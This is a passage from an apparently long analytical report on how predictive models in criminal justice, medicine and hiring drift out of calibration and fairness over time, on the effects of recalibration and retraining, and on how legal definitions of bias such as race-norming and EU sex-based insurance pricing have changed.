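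Those people may not be spread evenly across racial groups. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 people in one group have scores between 30% and 57%, but only 100 of every 1,000 in another. Even with identical slopes, the old model would wrongly label three times as many people per 1,000 in the first group. A proportional error can therefore widen a racial gap in decisions even when it is the same for all groups or somewhat smaller for the disadvantaged one. Montana and colleagues, who measured predictions but not how courts used them, point out that an inflated score may lead to someone being denied bail or parole, which can lead to further contact with the justice system and worsen racial inequality.

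The slopes may also show fairness drift. In the older generation, the six-factor model was about equally well calibrated for all three groups, with slopes between 0.95 and 1. In the younger generation, the slopes ranged from 0.45 to 0.60, so a model that had passed a test of equal calibration would probably have failed it later. Some of that spread could be chance, because each group had only 242 to 424 people across both generations.

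The models predict arrest, which depends on the police as well as on the person. According to Montana and colleagues, an earlier analysis of the same data found that changes in criminal behaviour and changes in policing contributed about equally to the difference between the generations. An old score therefore overstates risk partly because it reflects police practices that have since ended.

### How far the Chicago result reaches

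The sample is small and comes from one city. It also represents the general population, whereas courts score people who have already been arrested. The models built for the study predicted about as well as tools in actual use, but nobody has shown that any particular court's tool is off by 89%. The period was also unusual, since major types of arrest in Chicago fell by at least two-thirds. Many of these trends have since levelled off or reversed, and a model trained on years with few arrests would underpredict arrests if crime or enforcement rose again.

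Evidence from California suggests that the change between generations was not limited to Chicago. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) analysed records of all arrests in the state from 1980 to 2020. It looked only at violent felonies, where the police have less discretion and recent reforms had no direct effect. People born in 1993 or later were arrested at a rate 20% to 25% lower than earlier generations. If nothing else changed, a score calibrated on those earlier generations would overpredict their arrests by 25% to 33%, a serious error but much smaller than the one in Chicago.

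The Californian data also strengthen the case for unfairness between age groups. From 1994 to 2019, the violent felony arrest rate of 18- to 22-year-olds fell by more than half, from 1,712 to 840 per 100,000, while the rate for people in their late thirties and older rose. By 2018, 18-year-olds had a lower rate than adults as a whole. A tool that still treated youth as a strong sign of danger would exaggerate the risk of young defendants and could understate that of middle-aged defendants. PPIC did not test any tool, but it concluded that agencies need to adjust their tools for the decline among younger generations.

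Sampson's *Marked by Time* (2026), a book about the Chicago project, repeats the finding that models trained on the 1980s generation overpredicted arrest by more than 50%. The book uses the same sample, so it does not independently confirm the finding. It also reports that at age 20, people with high self-control from the 1980s generation had the same arrest rate as people with low self-control from the 1990s generation. Sampson concludes that the meaning of self-control had changed. The weights in the earlier table suggest a narrower reading. Low self-control raised the odds of arrest by nearly the same factor in both generations, so the change was mostly in the baseline risk.

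Montana and colleagues recommend updating tools often, giving more weight to recent cases, and adding measures of the social conditions that affect a whole generation. Updating is limited, though, because a model that predicts arrest between ages 17 and 24 can be trained only on people who have already turned 25, who are at least eight years older than the 17-year-olds it will score. An eight-year gap is within the range of age differences in the Chicago study. Tools that predict only a year or two ahead can be trained on much more recent cases.

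### Old tools in reformed courts

Many agencies far exceed that limit. Montana and colleagues say that ten or even more than fifteen years commonly pass between updates. Their example is the tool that New York City used to advise judges on whom to release before trial, which Sampson describes as unchanged for nearly two decades. *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson 2020), a brief from the city's Criminal Justice Agency, reports that the old tool dated from 2003 and that the agency began to replace it in November 2019, about sixteen years later. The New York tool predicted whether people would return to court, not whether the police would arrest them again, so it shows how long such tools stay in use, but not the size of the error found in Chicago.

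The replacement soon faced a different problem, because all of its training cases came from before a major change in the state's bail law. Its designers had wanted a tool that reflected current conditions. They included the Crime Lab New York, according to ideas42 (2021), a behavioural design firm that also took part. They analysed more than 1.6 million arrests from 2009 to 2015 and chose eight factors, six from the criminal record and two about community ties. On 1 January 2020, seven weeks after the first courts began using the tool, a state reform abolished bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. Judges came to rely more on supervised release, in which staff keep in contact with defendants and help them return to court.

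Koepke and Robinson's *Danger Ahead* calls the likely result *zombie predictions*. A model trained on data from an older bail system doesn't account for the ways a reform reduces risk, so it may keep overestimating risk after the reform. Suppose that 30% of defendants with a certain score used to miss court, and that a new reminder service cuts this to 20%. The tool will still report 30%, and a judge who trusts it may detain people whom the reform has made safe to release. The tool could also underestimate risk if a reform leads courts to release people they would previously have detained, and who are more likely to miss court than others with the same score.

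Early results from New York are not enough to tell which of these happened. Peterson reports that between November 2019 and March 2020, people with the top score of 25 points came to court 97.7% of the time, and people with 0 to 3 points only 36.1% of the time. The tool recommended release at similar rates for Black (83.9%), white (83.5%) and Hispanic (85.8%) defendants. So it ranked people well, but zombie predictions concern the level of risk, and a tool can rank people perfectly while overstating their risk. The level matters because judges receive a form showing an estimated rate of appearance. The figures also cover only a few months on either side of the reform, and most of the cases were still open.

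Judges often depart from the tool's advice, so a mistaken score does not always lead to a mistaken decision. Data Collaborative for Justice (2025) found that from 2021 to 2023 the tool recommended release without conditions for 79% of people charged with violent felonies, while judges granted such release to 25%. For misdemeanours the figures were 92% and 78%. Abandoning such tools would not necessarily remove cohort bias, since judges also learn from past cases and, as Montana and colleagues note, may be slow to recognise that the world has changed.

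An agency can use the date of a reform to tell which of its records came before it, but a change between generations becomes visible only as the younger one grows up. New York City's Criminal Justice Agency published a validation of its tool, *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025), more than five years after the bail reform. The agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) still describes a score based on the same 1.6 million cases, the newest of which are now about eleven years old.

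## Fairness gaps in medical models and the effect of retraining

The obvious remedy for an outdated risk score is to update it more often than the courts do. Medicine is a good place to test this because hospitals learn within weeks whether a surgical patient has died or been readmitted. Results so far show that updates often restore a model's overall performance but can narrow a fairness gap, widen it or leave it unchanged.

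### Recalibration and retraining

*Recalibration* keeps the old model and adjusts the scores it produces, whereas *retraining* learns the model again from newer data. In a common form of recalibration, a hospital replaces each old risk $p$ with a new risk $p'$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Recalibration estimates $a$ and $b$ from recent patients. With $b=1$, everyone's odds change by the same factor. As long as $b$ is positive, patients keep the same order of predicted risk, so recalibration cannot repair a model whose individual weights have gone out of date, as several had in the Chicago study. Retraining can, but it needs much more data. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) warns that retraining discards what the old model had learned, can fit noise in the new sample, and may do no better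 than recalibration.

Some declines need neither repair. Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses a model that flags patients at risk of suicidal behaviour. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 that number jumped to 136, after the hospital had started applying the model to a much broader range of patients. Among the original group of patients, it was 22.

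### Ten years of operations on US veterans

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) is the longest test of model updating and fairness in medicine, covering 1,739,666 operations in hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The researchers built three models to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They copied the structure of a risk calculator that American surgeons have used for more than ten years. Each model is a random forest trained on operations from 2013, with features that include illnesses, vital signs and the type of procedure, but not race.

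The researchers then scored every operation from 2014 to September 2023 and checked the results each quarter. They left one version of each model unchanged. For the other version, they used a drift detector to track calibration across all patients. When calibration worsened, they used a statistical test to choose the mildest correction that would help. All the available corrections were forms of recalibration, so the study did not test full retraining. The researchers recalibrated the death model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

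Each model flagged patients above a fixed risk: 3.8% for death, 8.8% for readmission and 3.7% for pneumonia. Some gaps existed from the start:

| Gap in 2013, in percentage points | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Black minus white patients | +2.0 | -0.5* | +1.3 |
| Accuracy, women minus men | +12.5 | +9.6 | +9.0 |
| Specificity, women minus men | +12.5 | +11.4 | +9.3 |
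| Sensitivity, women minus men | +8.6* | -13.8 | -17.9 |

Positive numbers favour Black patients or women, and an asterisk marks a gap that could be due to chance. The large advantage for women in the accuracy row is misleading. Women had fewer complications than men, and the readmission and pneumonia models gave fewer false alarms for them. Because most patients have no complications, fewer false alarms mean higher accuracy. But the pneumonia model was much more likely to miss a woman who developed pneumonia than a man who did.

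Over the next ten years the gaps moved in different directions:

| Gap | Frozen model | Effect of updating |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by race, readmission | Stable | None |
| Accuracy by race, pneumonia | Widened, to the disadvantage of Black patients | Both groups improved, but the gap stayed open |
| Accuracy by sex, readmission | Widened in women's favour | Returned almost to its starting size |
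| Accuracy by sex, death | Widened in women's favour | Partly reversed |
| Accuracy by sex, pneumonia | Widened in women's favour | None that the trend test could detect |
| Calibration by sex, pneumonia | Narrowed, because calibration worsened for men | Larger than in the frozen model, though calibration improved |

For pneumonia, the model was slightly more accurate for Black patients at the start. Accuracy then fell in both groups, but further among Black patients, and the racial gap grew. The gap must therefore have closed, reversed and ended up larger in favour of white patients. Someone who saw only the first year's figures would have found a slight disadvantage for white patients and no sign of the larger one that Black patients later faced.

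Davis and colleagues report in their results that updating had no effect on the sex gap in pneumonia, but in their discussion they say the gap eased somewhat. The trend test gives little support for any easing (*P* ≥ 0.73).

The last row of the table shows how one measure can improve while another gets worse. In the frozen pneumonia model, calibration became more equal between men and women as accuracy became less equal. The calibration gap narrowed only because men's predictions deteriorated while women's held steady, so neither group benefited. Updating the model then improved men's calibration more than women's, which left a larger gap but better predictions. This case supports Ceross and Zhu's recommendation to report each group's own rates next to any change in a gap.

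Updating also lowered the readmission model's sensitivity, which overall accuracy would not show. The frozen model had become more sensitive over the years, but the updates pushed sensitivity below its starting level. The frozen model's sensitivity probably rose because readmissions fell from 9.3% to 7.3% of operations, which left the old scores too high. More patients crossed the fixed cutoff, so the model caught more of the true cases and raised more false alarms. Recalibration lowered the scores and reversed both effects. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a hospital is more worried about missed patients or wasted follow-up.

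The study was exploratory. It tested many trends without formally correcting for multiple comparisons, although it used a stricter significance threshold than usual (*P* below 0.01). It compared only Black and white patients because other groups were too small. Its estimates for women are imprecise, and it measured predictions but not their effects on patients.

### Why an update for everyone can favour the majority

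The cohort contained 1,580,989 operations on men and 158,677 on women, about ten to one. An update that minimises average error over all patients therefore gives men's errors about ten times the weight of women's.

Suppose pneumonia scores have become 2 percentage points too high for men but are still right for women. The single shift that minimises squared error is the weighted average of what the two groups need:

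$$\frac{10 \times 2 + 1 \times 0}{11} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}.$$

After the update, men's scores are only 0.2 points too high, but women's scores, which were accurate before, are 1.8 points too low. The real case was milder because women's calibration also improved, though less than men's. Davis and colleagues think the difference is likely due to the unequal numbers of men and women.

The imbalance also affects the decision to update, because a detector that monitors only the overall average can miss drift confined to women.

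### Drift in a score that clinics use

Unlike the surgical models, which were built for research, the VA's Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score is in daily use. It estimates how likely each of more than five million veterans in primary care is to die or enter hospital within 90 days, and clinics get new scores every week. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined the version trained on 2016 data and introduced in January 2019.

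CAN reports a percentile, and several VA offices treat anyone at the 90th or above as high risk. The precision of that label fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between the 2016 and 2020 scores. The false positive rate rose only from 8.5% to 8.8%, but in a population this large, that meant 18,288 more people were wrongly labelled high risk. Accuracy and the AUC barely changed. Nearly all the change coincided with the pandemic, as Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores.

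Most of the lost precision has a simple cause. A score that always flags the top tenth has a precision of

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{0.1}.$$

The share of veterans who died or entered hospital fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. With sensitivity unchanged, that fall alone would have cut precision from 18.3% to about 14.5%. The extra false positives may also include veterans who were as ill as before but stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic. If so, the false positive count overstates how wrong the score was about their health.

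Ordinary recalibration would not have helped, because it leaves patients in the same order, so the top tenth would still contain the same people. Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones, such as the move to telehealth. However, they note that recalibration may not suit a percentile score.

The drift also undermined a measure of the quality of care. The VA tracks the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit, which stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020. But the group of high-risk veterans who had such a visit changed over that period. The proportion of them who neither died nor entered hospital within 90 days rose from 61.2% to 69.1%.

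These results cover veterans as a whole, so they do not show whether the drift affected some groups more than others. CAN does not use race, but *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* reports that an early analysis suggested its one-year mortality model labels too few Black veterans as high risk. Age has the most influence in that model, and Black veterans die younger than white veterans on average, so a Black veteran in his sixties may be at higher risk than his score indicates. This bias would have been present from the start, regardless of any later drift.

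### Old knowledge that retraining erases

Full retraining, unlike recalibration, risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network that learns only from new examples loses what it learned from old ones. This loss may affect some groups more than others.

Deepfake detectors, which distinguish photographs of real faces from synthetic ones, are a clear example of this because they need updating for every new image generator. Das, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Fake It*, trained one detector on 11 sets of fakes in the order in which they appeared. Without protection against forgetting, its average accuracy on all the sets seen so far had dropped to 46.6% by the fifth set. With each of three methods designed to prevent forgetting, the final average was between 88% and 93%.

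Fairness was not preserved as well. The researchers went back to images from the first generator and measured unfairness on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. SOYO, the method with the best overall accuracy, had an accuracy gap of 0.55 between skin tones, up from 0.07 before any updates, but its gap between men and women was still only 0.01. Unfairness also increased for most other combinations of method, group and measure, though by very different amounts. An organisation that tracked only average accuracy, or checked fairness only by sex, would have thought the updates were a success.

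Small group sizes explain part of this gap. Some methods store a small set of old examples and train on them again during each update. Das and colleagues found that each group's share of the stored examples matched its share of the training data, so the smallest groups got the least retraining. But another method, which limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, protected dark-skinned women (about 12% of the data) better than women with medium skin tones (about 34%). The researchers suspect that detectors forget the particular features they had used to judge faces from certain groups, but they have not identified those features.

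When the detector could keep all the old data and train on everything together, accuracy stayed near 99% and the skin-tone gap was 0.06. A much smaller medical study points the same way. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, used records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict which weeks would bring repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. They split the data into six batches by date and compared four policies. The last four columns show the average gap in sensitivity between two groups:

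| Data used at each update | AUC | Sex | Age | Caregiver's education | Family income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (never updated) | 0.59–0.62 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Random sample of all past batches | 0.64–0.65 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| All past batches | 0.64–0.65 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

In every column, using all past data beat never updating. Training on the latest batch alone produced larger gaps by age, education and income than the two policies that kept older data, but the smallest gap of all by sex. Bilionis and colleagues' conclusion that it consistently made the groups less equal therefore doesn't hold for sex. With so few patients, differences of a few hundredths may not mean much.

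Predictions were also unstable from one update to the next for 5.4% of children from lower-income families, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income families. The same was true for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones. A family whose child moves in and out of the high-risk category for no medical reason may stop trusting the warnings, even if the model is as accurate on average as before.

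Keeping old data seems to conflict with the Chicago study's advice to give recent cases more weight. The right choice depends on whether the relationships in the old data still hold. A fake made by an old generator is still correctly labelled as a fake, and old examples still show how to recognise it, but an arrest record from the 1990s reflects policing that has since changed. An organisation can test whether its old data still helps by training one model with it and one without, then comparing their results for each group on recent cases.

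### People missing from the new data

Hospitals often update a model by adding a new kind of data, such as laboratory results, that only some patients have. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated such an update with records of 78,475 emergency department visits. Three hours after each patient arrived, a model predicted whether the patient would need admission, and the 20% of visits with the highest scores went on an alert list.

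Adding laboratory results improved the predictions, and the list caught more of the patients who needed admission. But it caught only 4.2% of those who needed admission and had no results yet, while a model retrained on the old kinds of data caught 18.8%. At a second hospital, with 100,000 visits, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

The update had no new measurements for these patients, so it is not obvious why their position should change. Part of the answer lies in how a linear model combines its inputs:

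$$\text{score} = w_x x + h\,(w_h + w_z z) + \text{constant}.$$

Here $x$ stands for the old features, $z$ for the laboratory results, and $h$ is 1 for patients who have results and 0 for the rest. The term in brackets disappears for untested patients, but training estimates all the weights together. If a fast heart rate and a blood test both point to infection, training can shift some of heart rate's weight to the test. The model applies the reduced weight even to patients who never had the test. Untested patients also compete for places with tested patients whose scores have gone up. When the researchers replaced the laboratory results with random numbers, the loss disappeared, which confirms that useful new information was the cause.

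Doctors order tests for patients who worry them, so untested patients are less ill on average and some drop in their ranking is justified. But the catch rate counts only patients who turned out to need a bed. Siddappa and colleagues found a loss in the catch rate in every race, age, sex and insurance group they checked. Because the availability of test results differed by race, a group that doctors test less often would bear more of the loss.

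In hiring and lending, the missing records are usually outcomes. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The hypothetical firm in the first section accepted only 300 of 500 suitable women, so it has no record of how well the other 200 would have done the job. Its new data will come mostly from women whose qualifications the old model could already identify. Retraining on those records may correct the error slowly, or may never correct it if the model rejects everyone with a certain background.

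### When decisions shape the next data set

A successful medical model changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose it correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of complications, and doctors respond with a treatment that prevents half of them. Only 15 complications occur, so the model appears to have predicted twice the true risk. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) describes this effect and proposes comparing predictions with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment. A routine update would instead halve the predicted risks, and similar patients might then go untreated. Davis, Walsh and Matheny call this "updating away useful signals".

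This effect is hard to tell from real drift. At Vanderbilt, a readmission model began to predict more readmissions than occurred, which could mean that the hospital had become better at preventing them or that the model had gone out of date. The effect can also create unfairness. If staff act on alerts more often for one group, that group's complications will fall the most, and the next update will lower that group's scores the most.

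Researchers first analysed such loops in detail in policing. In a hypothetical city with two areas, a patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. The police make 1,000 visits a year, split evenly in the first year. After that, a model divides each year's visits in proportion to the crimes recorded the year before.

| Year | Visits to A | Visits to B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
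|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 20 | 141 | 859 | 14 | 95 |
| 30 | 59 | 941 | 6 | 103 |

In the second year the split is exactly right, because B has 52.4% of the crime and gets 52.4% of the visits. But the extra visits to B produce extra records, which the model counts as extra crime. The ratio between the areas grows by a tenth every year, although nothing in either area has changed.

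The original mathematical study, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), built on a simulation of drug policing in Oakland. The researchers modelled the records as coloured balls in an urn, adding a ball for every crime found. Their model never discards old records, so it changes more slowly than the figures in the table, but they proved that with rates of 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to B. With equal rates, the long-run split is random and depends on the starting records.

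The result assumes that patrols are the only source of records. Ensign and colleagues also derived the long-run split for a system that includes crimes reported by residents. Under their formula, A ends up with 46.4% of patrols if reports count for half of the data, which is close to the correct 47.6%. A gets 37.6% if reports count for a tenth, and 9% if they count for a hundredth. The danger therefore depends on how much a system's own decisions determine what gets recorded. Hospitals record nearly all deaths among their patients, with or without an alert, but they record many diagnoses only when someone orders a test, so a model trained on diagnoses is more exposed to this kind of loop than one trained on deaths.

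Correcting for the number of visits breaks the loop. Dividing crimes by visits in each row of the table gives rates of 10% and 11% every year. Ensign and colleagues showed that a similar adjustment to the inputs lets a system learn the true rates without changing its internal workings.

### Group-aware updating

*Group-aware updating* means using each group's results to decide when to update a model, how to correct it and whether to release the new version. The simplest form recalibrates each group separately, with its own values of $a$ and $b$. In the example with ten men to every woman, men's scores would fall by 2 points and women's would not change.

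Evidence for recalibrating each group separately is limited. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, group recalibration cut the average gap in selection rates by about 2.6 percentage points without reducing the AUC, but some of the economic conditions were simulated. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* found that a model in use at a hospital overestimated risk for both Black and white patients. Recalibration reduced its average squared error from 0.30 to 0.23 for Black patients and from 0.24 to 0.19 for white patients. Some differences in calibration between the groups remained, although the more detailed calibration curves no longer differed significantly.

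Another option is to give the model group membership as a feature. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) tested this in several artificial settings. Where people with the same features had different risks depending on their group, only the models without group membership were miscalibrated within groups. Where the features already accounted for the difference in risk between groups, adding group membership brought no general improvement. Using race in this way is controversial in medicine, as the later section on a kidney formula explains.

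Separate alert thresholds have the strongest support, but the evidence is for groups defined by missing data, not by race or sex. Siddappa and colleagues kept the updated model but gave untested patients the share of alerts they would have had under plain retraining. The list then caught untested patients who needed a bed as often, or almost as often, as the retrained model had, and other patients lost very little. The second hospital's records gave a similar result. The researchers had written down their prediction for that hospital before training any model on its data, which makes a lucky result less likely. Methods that tried to preserve the old ranking inside the model helped much less. Thresholds based on a protected group are a harder case because equalising one measure can make others less equal, as in the experiments with changing base rates.

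A hospital can also test an update on each group before release and reject it if it performs worse for one group. Davis and colleagues argue that hospitals will need explicit rules for this, including one for how much overall performance to give up to protect a smaller group, but they did not test such rules.

Small groups limit every version of this approach. Women had only about 3,700 operations per quarter across all the VA's surgical hospitals, which would mean fewer than 90 pneumonia cases at the overall rate. Chance alone would typically change that count by about nine. A correction based on one quarter could therefore adjust for random variation, while waiting a year for about four times as many cases would leave any real error in place for longer.

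## How public and legal definitions of bias change

The repairs described so far adjust the model to meet a fixed definition of fairness, but definitions also change. In 1981 the US government began adjusting job applicants' test scores by race to make hiring fairer, and in 1991 Congress banned the practice as discrimination. European insurers could charge men and women different prices until a court ruling took effect in 2012. Since 2025, US federal agencies have been abandoning a test of discrimination that dates from 1971. Each change made existing formulas either unacceptable or easier to defend, even though nobody had altered them.

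### Five parts that can change separately

A definition of bias has at least five parts, and changing any one of them can change whether an existing model counts as biased.

| Part of the definition | Example of a change | Effect on a model that stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups the law protects | Britain banned age discrimination at work in 2006 | A gap that has existed since launch starts to count |
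| How officials sort people into groups | A new category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin | The same decisions produce different gaps |
| Which inputs a model may use | The EU ban on using sex to set insurance prices | The model becomes unlawful, however accurate it is |
| Which outcomes a test compares | A switch from precision to sensitivity | The model can fail with the same figures that it passed with |
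| Whether intent or effect matters | US agencies dropping disparate impact | A gap stops counting unless somebody intended it |

Changing demographic categories can reveal a disparity in a model's decisions even when the model stays the same. The US federal standard long counted people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as white. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget gave them their own category and merged the separate questions on race and Hispanic origin. Suppose an employer's model accepts 500 of 1,000 applicants recorded as white, including 30 of the 100 who are of Middle Eastern or North African origin. Under the old categories, the white selection rate is 50% and the disparity within that group doesn't show. Under the new ones, the model accepts 52% of white applicants and 30% of Middle Eastern or North African applicants. The ratio of the second rate to the first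 is 0.57, far below the four-fifths threshold for possible discrimination.

Legal definitions of sex have also changed, twice in Britain. A Scottish law sets a target for the share of women on public boards, and campaigners went to court over whom it counts as a woman. EU Law Analysis recounts that in December 2022 a Scottish judge held that a gender recognition certificate changes a person's sex for all legal purposes. In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court decided that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex. A trans woman with a certificate therefore counted towards the target after the first ruling but not after the second. In the United States, a presidential order of January 2025 told federal agencies to recognise only two sexes, fixed at conception. Few people change category under such rulings, so most gaps between men and women will barely change, but the figures for transgender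 people may change a lot or disappear from the records.

### How test designers argued about fairness

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination in employment (Title VII) and in programmes that receive federal money (Title VI). Critics soon asked whether job tests and college entrance exams broke the new law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the resulting search for a mathematical definition of fairness. This history applies to AI systems because a test that adds up points for each answer works like a simple model that adds up weighted features.

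Anne Cleary, who worked for a testing company, gave the first formal definition of bias. She called a test biased if a single formula for everybody gave predictions that were consistently too high or too low for some group. In the 1960s she compared students' entrance exam scores with their later grades at three colleges, identifying Black students partly from class photographs. She found little evidence of bias by this definition.

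Other researchers objected that her definition ignored the different error rates that arise when groups have different base rates. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed that the ratio of people a test selects to people who would succeed should be the same in every group. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal sensitivity, and Robert Linn described equal precision without recommending it. By 1976 researchers had also considered requiring both equal sensitivity and equal specificity. Machine-learning researchers later arrived at several of the same definitions, including Cole's, which they have called equal opportunity since 2016.

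Richard Darlington showed in 1971 how far apart the definitions were. He wrote each one as the correlation $\rho_{AR}$ that a fair test should have between group and score. It depends on the correlation between group and later performance ($\rho_{AY}$) and the correlation between score and performance ($\rho_{RY}$). Take a test with $\rho_{AY}=0.2$ and $\rho_{RY}=0.5$:

| Definition | Fair value of $\rho_{AR}$ | Value here |
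|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | $\rho_{AY}/\rho_{RY}$ | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | $\rho_{AY}$ | 0.2 |
| No link between group and score among equally good performers | $\rho_{AY}\times\rho_{RY}$ | 0.1 |
| No link between group and score at all | 0 | 0 |

A test whose scores had a correlation of 0.4 with group would be fair by Cleary's definition and unfair by the other three. The first three definitions agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or performance is unrelated to group. Cleary's definition also permits a larger difference between groups when a test predicts performance less accurately. If $\rho_{RY}$, the correlation between scores and performance, fell to 0.3, the correlation between scores and group that counts as fair would rise from 0.4 to 0.67.

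Research on such definitions almost stopped after a journal devoted an issue to them in March 1976. Researchers had found that the definitions conflicted and that choosing among them required a value judgment, which could not be derived from statistics, though nobody had refuted the definitions themselves. Looking back in 2001, Cole added that the profession and the public often disagreed about what was fair. Test designers turned to a narrower question, whether people of equal ability from different groups have the same chance of answering a particular question correctly. They usually measured ability by the total test score, so this method can find a biased question but will miss a bias shared by all the questions.

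The choice among definitions then fell to government agencies, courts and Congress, which had to decide real cases.

### Adjusting test scores by race

The US Employment Service, which refers job seekers to employers, used a test called the General Aptitude Test Battery. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average, so referring people in order of their raw scores would have excluded many of them. In 1981 the service began ranking each applicant only against others in the same group (Black, Hispanic or everyone else), a practice critics called *race-norming*. It gave employers the resulting percentiles but not the applicants' race. According to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, part of an official review published in 1989, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 could both receive a percentile score of 70.

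Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the Employment Service introduced the method without public debate. That same year, according to the National Academies, a new administration at the Justice Department took a sharply different view of race-conscious hiring. Two parts of the government now defined discrimination in opposite ways. In 1986 the Justice Department threatened to sue, and the Employment Service agreed not to expand the method until the review was complete.

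The reviewers illustrated the problem with a study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters who had taken the test and whose supervisors had rated their work. The last column of the table comes from a simulation in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, a 1994 article by Gottfredson, who opposed the practice. She raised the Black carpenters' scores until good workers of both races had similar chances of passing.

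| Measure | White | Black | Black, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 76% | 29% | 69% |
| Good workers who pass (sensitivity) | 85% | 50% | 88% |
| Passers who are good workers (precision) | 87% | 62% | 45% |
| Number passing ÷ number of good workers (Thorndike) | 0.97 | 0.81 | 1.94 |

The unadjusted test was unfair to Black carpenters in terms of sensitivity, since half of the good ones failed it, but it favoured them in terms of precision, because a Black carpenter who passed was less likely to be a good worker than a white carpenter who passed. The adjustment closed the gap in sensitivity and widened the gap in precision from 25 to 42 percentage points. These percentages are based on a small sample (only 16 of the Black carpenters were rated as good), and they depend on the supervisors' ratings being fair.

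The reviewers thought sensitivity mattered more, and their argument turned on how weakly the test predicted job performance. Let $m$ be the difference between two groups' average scores and $r$ the correlation between score and performance, with both measured in standard deviations. If the test predicts equally well for both groups, their average performance differs by $rm$. Among people who perform equally well, the remaining difference in scores is

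$$m - r \times rm = m(1-r^2).$$

The reviewers estimated $r$ at about 0.3. At that value, the average scores of equally good workers from the two groups would still differ by about 91% of the gap between the groups' overall averages. They concluded that some adjustment was justified so that the test's weakness did not mainly hurt groups already harmed by discrimination.

Gottfredson and other critics replied that the committee had presented a political preference as science. They pointed out that the test also rejected good white workers with low scores, who would get no adjustment. They added that the Black and Hispanic applicants most likely to gain were those with relatively high scores, because the service referred applicants from the top down. Both objections are fair, but the second concerns who benefits within a group and doesn't refute the finding that good Black workers were failing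 more often.

Congress settled the legal question in Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which bans employers and referral agencies from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. By then, about 30 state agencies were using the test to assess some 600,000 applicants a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*. The tables that converted raw scores into percentiles had not changed, but the law now treated a practice designed to remove bias as unlawful discrimination.

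The ban also limits what builders of hiring models can do today. Separate thresholds for each group restored equal selection rates in Asiaee and Aryan's experiments, but an American employer that set different thresholds by race on a hiring test would break Section 106. Hospitals and lenders fall under other laws.

### The end of sex-based insurance prices in the EU

For EU insurers, the change concerned one input, the customer's sex. Directive 2004/113 required equal prices for men and women, but Article 5(2) let countries exempt insurers that had accurate statistics showing that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged the exemption. On 1 March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union declared it invalid from 21 December 2012, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU*. The court's *Judgment of the Court* (2011)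 states that the exemption worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment because it had no time limit.

The ban did not require anyone to show that the insurers' statistics were wrong, so a pricing model could be perfectly calibrated for men and women and still become unlawful. According to EIOPA, the EU's insurance regulator, the ban applied only to contracts made after the deadline, so a formula could remain lawful for old policies after it became unlawful for new ones.

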